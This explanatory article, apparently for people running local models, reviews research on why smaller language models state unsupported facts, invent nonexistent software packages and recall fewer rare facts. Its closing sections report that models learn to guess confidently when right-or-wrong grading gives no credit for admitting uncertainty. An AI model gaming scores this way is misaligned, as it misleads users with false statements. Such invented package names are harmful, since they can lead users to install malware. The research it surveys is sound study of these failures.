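Some requests were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others involved plausible software that did not exist, such as "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictional JavaScript package. When asked how to use it, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, supplied an installation command, example code and a security tip. Someone who follows such instructions could install malware, because an attacker can publish a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent.

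The table gives the share of requests for which models wrote code with no basis in any real software or algorithm. This includes answers that gave the code after warning that something might be wrong.

| Size of model | Models tested | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
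| 80B and above | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models did better at both kinds of request, but the improvement on invented names was much smaller, and its correlation with model size fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A plausible reason is that thousands of texts explain the famous limits of computer science, but no one documents that a particular package has never existed. A model therefore has to know nearly all the real names to reject a fictional one.

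Model age accounts for some of the trend. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Post-training changed over those years, so the table would probably show some improvement even if all the models were the same size.

Comparisons within model families give a mixed answer. Qwen2.5-Coder's hallucination rate fell from 69 per cent at 7B to 37 per cent at 32B, and release year doesn't explain the difference because both models came out in the same year. Both gpt-oss models hallucinated on 46 per cent of all requests. The 120B version did slightly better than the smaller one on theoretical impossibilities (26 per cent against 30) but no better on invented names (80 per cent against 79). Going from a small model to a medium one seems to reduce this kind of error, but the benefit of going larger is uncertain.

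Some models that fit on a home computer did better than much larger ones. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated on 29 per cent of the requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, hallucinated on 53 per cent. Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 similar tasks that did have solutions and found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 answers across all 17 models, so Gemma did not achieve its lower rate by refusing everything.

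The request affected the outcome more than the choice of model did, explaining 34 per cent of the variation compared with 15 per cent. Wording also mattered. Models hallucinated on 64 per cent of requests phrased as routine work for internal documentation and 44 per cent of those phrased as a quick question. Someone who switches from a local model to a larger one but keeps asking for packages by half-remembered names will still get some invented packages.

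### Do larger models get worse faster over a long answer?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that bigger models are less reliable. It studied how the share of unsupported claims changes from the beginning of a long answer to the end. The main results come from Alibaba's Qwen3 family in six sizes, from 0.6B to 32B, with smaller sets from two other families. A Claude model with web search checked the claims.

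Chakrabarti fitted a curve to the results and measured "degradation", the relative increase in the rate of unsupported claims from the start of the answer (u₀) to the end (u₁), or (u₁ − u₀)/u₀. Larger models look worse by this measure. On 401 prompts on a wide range of topics, degradation was 14 per cent for the 0.6B model and 153 per cent for the 32B model.

However, the degradation figures are relative to each model's starting error rate, so a model that begins with few errors needs only a few more to double its rate. Calculating the error rate at the end of the answer from the published starting rates and degradation figures changes the order of the models.

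| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Degradation | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 72% | 14% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38% | 57% | 49% | 19 |
| 4B | 27% | 49% | 87% | 23 |
| 8B | 21% | 42% | 97% | 20 |
| 14B | 19% | 34% | 82% | 15 |
| 32B | 11% | 28% | 153% | 17 |

On these prompts, each model makes fewer unsupported claims than the next smaller one, at both the start and the end of its answers. The 32B model's rate at the end is about the same as the 4B model's rate at the start. The 4B model also has the largest increase from start to end, in percentage points.

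The paper's most dramatic figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from biographies and depends on a ceiling effect. The 1.7B model began with 90 per cent of its claims unsupported. Since that rate can't exceed 100 per cent, the model could degrade by at most 11 per cent relative to where it started. The 32B model began at 14 per cent, so it had far more room to get worse.

Chakrabarti anticipates the objection about small denominators and answers that a claim's position in the answer has a statistically significant effect in nearly every case. This shows that answers get less accurate as they go on, but not that larger models decline faster. The fitted curves also give the change in the odds that a claim is unsupported, a measure that doesn't require dividing by the starting rate. On the broad topics, those odds multiply by about 2.7 over the course of an answer for the 4B model and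 3.1 for the 32B model, and the margins of error overlap. On biographies, they multiply by 5.9 at 4B and 5.2 at 32B. The effect grows between 0.6B and 4B but shows little sign of a trend beyond that.

The prompts about subjects from real chatbot conversations are better evidence for the paper's claim. The 32B model's unsupported share rose from 45 per cent at the start of the answer to about 85 per cent at the end. The 14B model started worse, at 54 per cent, but finished at about 70 per cent, and the 4B model finished at 82 per cent. Over the whole answer, the 14B model did best of the three. This result is hard to attribute to a small denominator, but it comes from only 48 subjects, and Chakrabarti excluded those that models nearly always or nearly never got wrong.

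Like ul Islam and colleagues, Chakrabarti found that one false claim makes another more likely. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8B model's next claim was unsupported 50 per cent of the time after an unsupported claim and 29 per cent of the time after a supported one. The 0.6B model's rates were 80 and 74 per cent. The ratio between the two rates is higher for the larger model, 1.7 against 1.1, but that model still made fewer errors in both situations. The ceiling also limits the smaller model's ratio, which can't exceed 1.35 because 74 per cent of its claims were unsupported even after a supported one.

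Chakrabarti also tested whether early errors help to cause later ones. After a model's first unsupported claim, software used a larger model as a reference to adjust the probabilities of the next tokens. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent, depending on the model. The experiment is good evidence that errors can multiply as a model writes an answer, and that missing knowledge is not the only problem. The method would not help someone with a small computer, because the larger model has to run alongside the smaller one.

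Some of the decline may instead occur because biographies tend to open with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which are harder to get right. The statistical model accounts for some answers being harder than others, but not for facts getting harder within an answer. No human checked the verifier's labels. Chakrabarti also ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

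For someone using a local model, the decline in accuracy over the course of an answer matters more than the dispute over whether model size affects it. On broad topics, about a quarter of the 4B model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and half at the end. Such a model has fewer chances to go wrong in a short answer to a narrow question, and the last paragraphs of a long answer need the most checking.

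## Why does a smaller model hold fewer facts?

A model stores facts in its parameters, so a smaller model has room for fewer. The facts it lacks are mostly those that appear rarely in its training text. Training choices and quantization also affect how much a model of a given size can recall, though usually less than a large difference in size does.

### Some facts cannot be worked out

A model that has learned to multiply can work out 2 to the power of 100 without having seen the answer, but it can't work out the year a particular bridge opened. The year can't be derived from the bridge's name or from arithmetic, so the model must either have it stored in its parameters or guess.

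Information theory measures the size of such a fact in bits. Identifying one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so a choice between two takes one bit and a choice among four takes two. If a bridge could equally well have opened in any of 500 years, its opening year takes about 9 bits. Background knowledge can narrow the range, since no steel suspension bridge dates from 1600, but the model still needs space to store which of the remaining years is correct. A skill such as multiplication is different because one method works for every pair of numbers, and better training may teach that method more compactly.

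### How many bits fit in a parameter

A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of knowledge. Experiments find that models hold far less than that.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and gender. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people. Because the details were random, the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn, which was 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

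The researchers measured how much a model had stored from the probability it gave to each true detail. For example, there were 300 possible universities, so a model that has learned nothing about a person gives the right one a probability of 1/300, and a model that has memorized it gives a probability of 1. A model that gives the right university a probability of p has stored log₂(300p) bits about it, which is 0 in the first case and 8.2 in the second. Adding up the bits for every detail about every person gives the model's total.

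The best models of each size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The shape of the network made little difference. To reach 2 bits, each fact had to appear 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could use what they had stored. They trained each model to answer questions about half the people, then asked it about the other half, and the models could use most of the stored knowledge in their answers.

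Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead of biographies. A model can't predict a random sequence unless it has memorised it, so its success at prediction measures how much it has stored. They trained models on larger and larger sets until the total amount memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used to memorise more data.

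The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted any information about the sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted details that a model could supply when given a name, which is closer to answering a question. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter depends on the task and the training, but in all three experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

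The table applies the two main estimates to a small local model, a large local model and Kimi K3.

| Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 billion bits (1 GB) | 14.4 billion bits (1.8 GB) |
| 27 billion | 54 billion bits (6.8 GB) | 97 billion bits (12 GB) |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 trillion bits (700 GB) | 10 trillion bits (1,260 GB) |

The last row is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments had half a billion parameters. They also found that a dense model stored about 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer. Adjusting for that would reduce Kimi K3's 700 GB to about 540 GB.

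### Why real models recall far less

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7B model could hold all of it. In practice, small models recall far less. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, answered only 16 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly.

One reason is that few facts get 1,000 exposures. Another is that useful facts compete with everything else in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing their biographies of invented people with "junk", text about 100 million other invented people, each mentioned too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Junk made up seven eighths of the tokens. The useful facts still got 100 exposures each, but the models stored only about a twentieth as much of them as they did without the junk. For a 4B model, that would mean a drop from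 0.5 GB to about 25 MB.

Much of the web, such as product codes and minor listings, resembles this junk. The damage shrank when the useful facts came up more often. At 1,000 exposures, the models stored only 1.3 times less than they had with 100 exposures and no junk. Text that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Marking the useful biographies with a special token cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect by putting the website's name at the start of each page.

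A small model is also trained on far more text than it can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 TB of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise 3.6 GB. They found that once the training text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual passages and learns more general patterns. These patterns help with fluency and reasoning, but a model can't work out the year a bridge opened from them. Facts also share the parameters with grammar, vocabulary, programming languages and everything else the model can do.

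### Rare facts go first

A few facts appear on millions of web pages, while many appear on only one or two. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, in which the thousandth most common word appears roughly a thousandth as often as the most common one. Each time a fact comes up in training, the model's parameters shift slightly towards reproducing it. Common facts get many such adjustments, but rare ones get too few for the model to retain them, because other facts compete for the same parameters.

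Kandpal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that models answer trivia questions more accurately when their training text contains more documents relevant to the answer. They used models whose training text they could search, and counted the relevant documents for each question. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, the researchers trained a model again without the relevant documents for some questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

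Size also affected accuracy on common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents in the training data, the version of BLOOM with 176 billion parameters was more than four times as accurate as the one with 560 million. A very small model can therefore miss facts that its training text repeated many times.

A fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI (2026) compared questions about names with questions about founding or opening years. For obscure subjects, models gave the right name 30 per cent of the time and the right year 26 per cent of the time. For prominent subjects, they gave the right name 73 per cent of the time and the right year 47 per cent of the time. The number of people who read a subject's English Wikipedia page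 was a better predictor of what models knew than the number of languages in which the subject had a page.

Models do well on the founding years of academic journals and badly on those of towns. Li suggests this is because bibliographies constantly repeat publication details, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Someone using a small local model can't assume that it will get dates and other details right just because a place or company is well known.

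### A test designed to measure stored facts

Li designed the test to measure how strongly a model's knowledge depends on its size, across many models. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of rarity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, and the harder ones came mainly from Wikidata and databases of computer scientists. Benjamin and Lawrence, who replicated the first version of the study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, give examples. A first-tier question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a fifth-tier one asks for the research field of Martina Zitterbart (computer networking) and one work, colleague or institution associated with her.

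Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Li then tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and measured how much accuracy in each tier rose with every tenfold increase in size.

| Tier | Smallest reference model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
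|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

Model size matters most for facts between the first tier and the last two, because even quite small models hold most of the first tier and almost no open model holds much of the last two.

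Averaged over all the tiers, accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li's fitted line is A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.24, where A is accuracy as a fraction and N is parameters in billions. It gives about 34 per cent for a 4B model, 47 per cent for a 27B model and 75 per cent for a 1.6T model. Size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy among the 93 models (R² = 0.910).

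The storage experiments imply that a model 400 times as large as another should hold about 400 times as many facts. It can still answer only twice as many questions, because each tier has the same number of questions while the world contains far more rare facts than common ones. A model therefore has to store many more facts to gain the same number of points in a rarer tier.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result that such models use nearly all their parameters for storage. By this evidence, Gemma 4 26B A4B should know more than a dense 4B model, even though both use about 4 billion parameters for each token. Benjamin and Lawrence think the comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have similar numbers of active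 parameters, so differences in that number can explain little of the variation in accuracy. In the first version of the study, estimates of a model's size from its accuracy were only about 13 per cent worse when size meant active rather than total parameters.

Letting a model reason before it answers did little to make up for missing facts. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy in 18 of them, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points, but the benefit disappeared in the hardest tier. Reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply missing ones.

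### How far to trust the result

Some of the link between size and accuracy comes from how Li chose the questions. Li used the reference models to sort the questions, and also discarded about 15 per cent of candidates because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one did not. Li also refitted the line with each model left out in turn, and it predicted the omitted model almost as well. But when the omitted model was a reference model, Li had still used it to choose the questions.

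SimpleQA is a better check, because these reference models were not used to choose its questions. Among ten open models with published SimpleQA scores, size accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Ten models is a small sample, but the result agrees with Li's.

The first version of the study had more serious problems. Li said that an AI agent and Claude Code produced it in about four days and that nobody reviewed it before publication. Benjamin and Lawrence found that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One question was which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. They also found that, contrary to the paper's description, the code raised negative scores to zero, which helped small models that guessed a lot. R² ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 depending on the scoring method.

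Li has since removed 89 faulty questions and stopped deducting points for wrong answers. A refusal now scores the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model appears to hold fewer facts than it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1 per cent. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one 85 per cent. Caution probably accounts for most of the drop, since there is little reason to think the newer model holds far fewer facts.

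Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their accuracy, but these estimates are too rough to rely on. The 90 per cent prediction band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections to Li's first version had cut the estimate for the same model from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion.

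The band's factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy, so two local models of the same size can differ noticeably in what they recall. At the extremes, Nvidia's 70B Nemotron scored like a typical model of 490 billion parameters, while Meta's 109B Llama 4 Scout scored like one of 18 billion, possibly because it often declined to answer.

### Newer models reason better but know little more

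Small models have improved quickly at other tasks. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a Tsinghua University group, introduced capability density to measure this. It is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the number that model actually has. A 4B model that performs like an 8B reference model has a density of 2. The Tsinghua group found that the highest density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). At that rate, density would rise about twelvefold in a year.

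Li tested whether the same trend applies to rare facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it did, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn this finding in the first version by allowing for differences between developers and model families and by changing the scoring, but it held in every test.

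In developers' published scores, the trend varies from test to test. The first row of the table uses the 93 models in Li's main fit, which give a slightly lower figure than the set of 100.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Open models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Common to very rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Hard factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
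| MMLU | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | The same, with harder reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |

Some of the gain on the last three tests may come from developers training for them, but the pattern is still the one the storage argument predicts. It also explains how Qwen3.5 27B could match GPT-5 on a general index of abilities yet remain well behind it on AA-Omniscience.

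Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law, but Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts. They also doubt the law itself, partly because its reference models were tiny and partly because the rise in density could simply reflect developers using more computing power on small models.

The data are also consistent with small models slowly coming to hold more facts. The upper end of Li's margin of error is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, which is close to the 4.8 points that come from doubling a model's size. The data do rule out progress as rapid as that seen on reasoning tests.

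### What training can change

A developer can't raise a model's capacity much by training, but can influence what fills it. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that it helps to repeat useful facts, reword them, and filter out junk. A model trained on only one form of each biography stored nearly as much as one trained on varied forms, but could hardly use any of it to answer questions. Training on forty rewrites of each biography by another model only slightly reduced the number of bits stored, even though the rewrites added irrelevant details.

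Many small models learn partly from a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model learns from the token that came next in the text, and also learns to match the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities provide more information per token, but they help only if they are good.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested how distillation affects factual recall. The researchers trained a 1B model from the open OLMo-2 family with teachers of 1B, 7B and 13B. In early training, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. They then took a student that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and tried distillation in mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller and better collection of text. With the 7B teacher, standard distillation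 raised the average reasoning score from 26 to 36 per cent, but factual recall fell from 30.3 to 29.0 per cent.

The researchers trace the loss to facts the teacher itself is uncertain about. They sorted factual questions into five groups by the teacher's uncertainty. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67 per cent of the facts in the most certain group and only 5 per cent in the least certain. So the facts it still had to learn were mostly ones on which the teacher gave little guidance. For the least certain group, distillation roughly halved the push towards the correct token.

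However, the loss of 1.3 points was small and disappeared after post-training, when both versions recalled about 27.5 per cent of the facts. Post-training lowered the ordinary version's recall by nearly 3 points, more than distillation had lowered recall in mid-training. He and colleagues also found that using the teacher only for tokens on which it was confident limited the loss. In this experiment, distillation improved reasoning without a matching gain in knowledge, but it did not explain why a small model lacks facts.

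Another common method, training a small model on a larger one's written reasoning, also seems to teach it how to work through problems more than it teaches facts. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Qwen3 4B gained 23.3 points from reasoning that reached correct answers and 21.5 points from reasoning that reached wrong ones. If the model had mainly been learning facts, the reasoning that reached wrong answers should have helped it much less.

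It is hard to tell from a small model's published scores how much it knows. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that most studies report what a student model retains on a main test and leave out what it loses elsewhere. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that students can also inherit a teacher's overconfidence, most often on questions that require stored knowledge, where extra reasoning cannot replace a missing fact.

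### What quantization costs

Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantizing their models to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on what they stored. At 4 bits, however, capacity fell from about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7, even though 4 bits should be more than enough to hold 2.

Real models lose less. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 9,696 factual queries about subjects such as capital cities, company bosses and people's parents. They used several common quantization methods, so most entries in the table are ranges. One version of Llama 3 counts as 4-bit here because the paper's list of models describes it that way, although the paper labels its results 8-bit.

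| Model | Unquantized | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 70.3–70.6%, and one at 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.4–72.2% |

At 8 bits, the models lost less than 1 point. At 4 bits, they usually lost between 2.5 and 6. Allen-Zhu and Li probably found a greater loss because they had filled their models to capacity, which left no spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models in a family lose more, but apart from the one very low score, the two Qwen models' losses differ by less than a point.

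The models lost accuracy mainly on facts they already recalled unreliably. Qwen2.5 7B got every capital city right at every setting, but its accuracy on company bosses fell from 49 per cent to between 39 and 46 per cent at 4 bits. Queries about better-known facts may therefore understate the effect of 4-bit quantization on rarer ones.

Someone whose computer has limited memory usually has to choose between a larger model at 4 bits and a smaller one at higher precision. For factual recall, these results favour the larger model. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 14B needs about 7 GB for its parameters and answered about 70 per cent of the queries correctly in two of its three versions. The unquantized 7B model needs about 14 GB and answered 63 per cent correctly.

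The third 4-bit version of the 14B model, made with a method called GPTQ, scored only 25 per cent. It correctly named 79 per cent of capital cities and 2 per cent of company bosses. GPTQ lowered the 7B model's score by only about 3 points, so the problem is probably with that particular 14B file. If a local model gets capital cities wrong, downloading a different version may fix it.

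## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer, but many models guess instead. Pretraining teaches a model to write plausible text whether or not it has the facts, and later training often scores "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. Both causes apply to models of every size. Developers can train small models to decline, but so far the models trained this way have also given many fewer correct answers.

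In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model far too large for a home computer, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as the birthday is in the autumn.

### How pretraining teaches a model to guess

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model would learn to make such errors even from training text that contained none. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict.

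Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in it. Then about a fifth of the birthday statements in any further text should give birthdays that are missing from the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of real text. If a model matches those frequencies well, about a fifth of the birthdays it writes will therefore be ones that weren't in its training data. The data doesn't show which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so almost all of them, or about 20 per cent of the birthdays the model writes, will be wrong.

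The 2025 paper gives a version of this bound that covers questions and answers. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model departs from the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays, s is 0.20 and m is 364. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so a model with a δ of zero would get at least 19 per cent of its answers wrong.

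Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model can match the text and keep its error rate down to about s, so a model doesn't have to get repeated facts wrong for statistical reasons. Yet models often invent academic references, even though most papers appear in many lists and indexes. Kalai and Vempala, who give this example, suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it applies to the largest models too, but a small model also gets repeated facts wrong when it had no room to store them.

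The original proof simplifies by assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each document states at most one arbitrary fact, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. The first assumption makes the result more worrying, because real training text contains errors that a model can copy. The last matters most in practice, because a model that can narrow down the answer from other clues will make fewer errors than the bound implies.

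The proof also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that a "fact" in this framework is a statement that the source of the documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it writes something that is not in Wikipedia.

### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

Kalai and colleagues reach their result by comparing writing valid statements with recognising them. They consider a test in which half the statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can be used to classify the statements, because it assigns a probability to each one. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above a certain threshold.

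They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus δ and a term that is small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones. If the model misjudges 10 per cent of the statements in the test, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes will be wrong. On facts it has no information about, the model can only guess at random, so it misjudges half the statements and nearly everything it writes on the subject is false.

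This explains why models rarely misspell words but often get dates wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

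### Why the bound does not rule out "I don't know"

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the same is true of a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database and declines all others. The bound allows for both because their output looks nothing like the training text, so their δ is large. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

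In their title, "calibrated" means that a model's output matches the frequencies of real text, rather than the usual meaning, that a model is right as often as its confidence suggests. A model that declines to answer when unsure can still be calibrated in the usual sense.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, seldom says it does not know because its training text contains few examples of people saying so. As Kalai and Vempala note, writers rarely stop mid-sentence to admit that they have no idea. Later training can change this. It makes the model worse at predicting text, but that hardly matters to someone who wants answers to questions.

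### Example answers can teach the wrong lesson

Fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, can encourage guessing. When an example answer contains a fact the model never learned, training on that answer teaches the model to state something it has no basis for.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the example answers contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had known before. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as hallucinations falling at first and rising later, so a developer can avoid some of the harm by stopping training early.

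A small model can also learn a confident manner from a larger one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers written by ChatGPT. Human raters judged their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests found little or no improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover. The models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its facts, and the raters had mostly missed the difference.

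Both experiments used models now several generations old, and developers have since become more careful about what they copy. But *Distillation Traps and Guards* found inherited overconfidence in 2026, which suggests that the problem remains.

R-Tuning keeps the unfamiliar facts in the training data but trains the model to say when it is unsure. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the developer first asks the model all the training questions. Each training example then gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it did not. The model learns to express doubt on the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

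Training a model to say it does not know works better for some kinds of question than others. *TIAR* (2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on questions that have no proper answer. The model declined 96 per cent of questions about things nobody knows, but only 46 per cent of questions built on a false premise. Neither figure measures how often the model declines questions that have an answer it does not know.

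### Right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning and test them on benchmarks, and both need a score. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses on 365 questions about birthdays it doesn't know will gain about one point and make about 364 false statements, which lose it no points.

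Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know." The tenth may give some, but it can score that response below an answer that contains errors.

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its own models show how ranking by accuracy can favour a model that guesses. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would put the newer model ahead.

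Kalai and colleagues propose a larger deduction, stated in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives this expected score for several thresholds. Declining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
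|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The AA-Omniscience index corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends penalizing wrong answers in mainstream benchmarks rather than in special hallucination tests, because a model that does well on one such test by admitting uncertainty still loses points on all the other benchmarks. Even when a model can search the web, right-or-wrong grading rewards it for guessing over admitting that it does not know if the search finds nothing useful.

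The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Experiments that change only the reward during training provide better evidence.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report early experiments of this kind on two models with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. They trained some copies with the usual right-or-wrong reward and others with a penalty for errors. They scored every copy by a rule equivalent to the one above: a correct answer earns 1−t, a wrong one loses t and declining earns nothing. The table gives points per 100 questions on two factual question sets, averaged over thresholds (t) of 0.6 and 0.8.

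| Model | TriviaQA, right-or-wrong reward | TriviaQA, penalty for errors | NQ-Open, right-or-wrong reward | NQ-Open, penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −13.6 | −0.4 | −18.6 | −0.4 |
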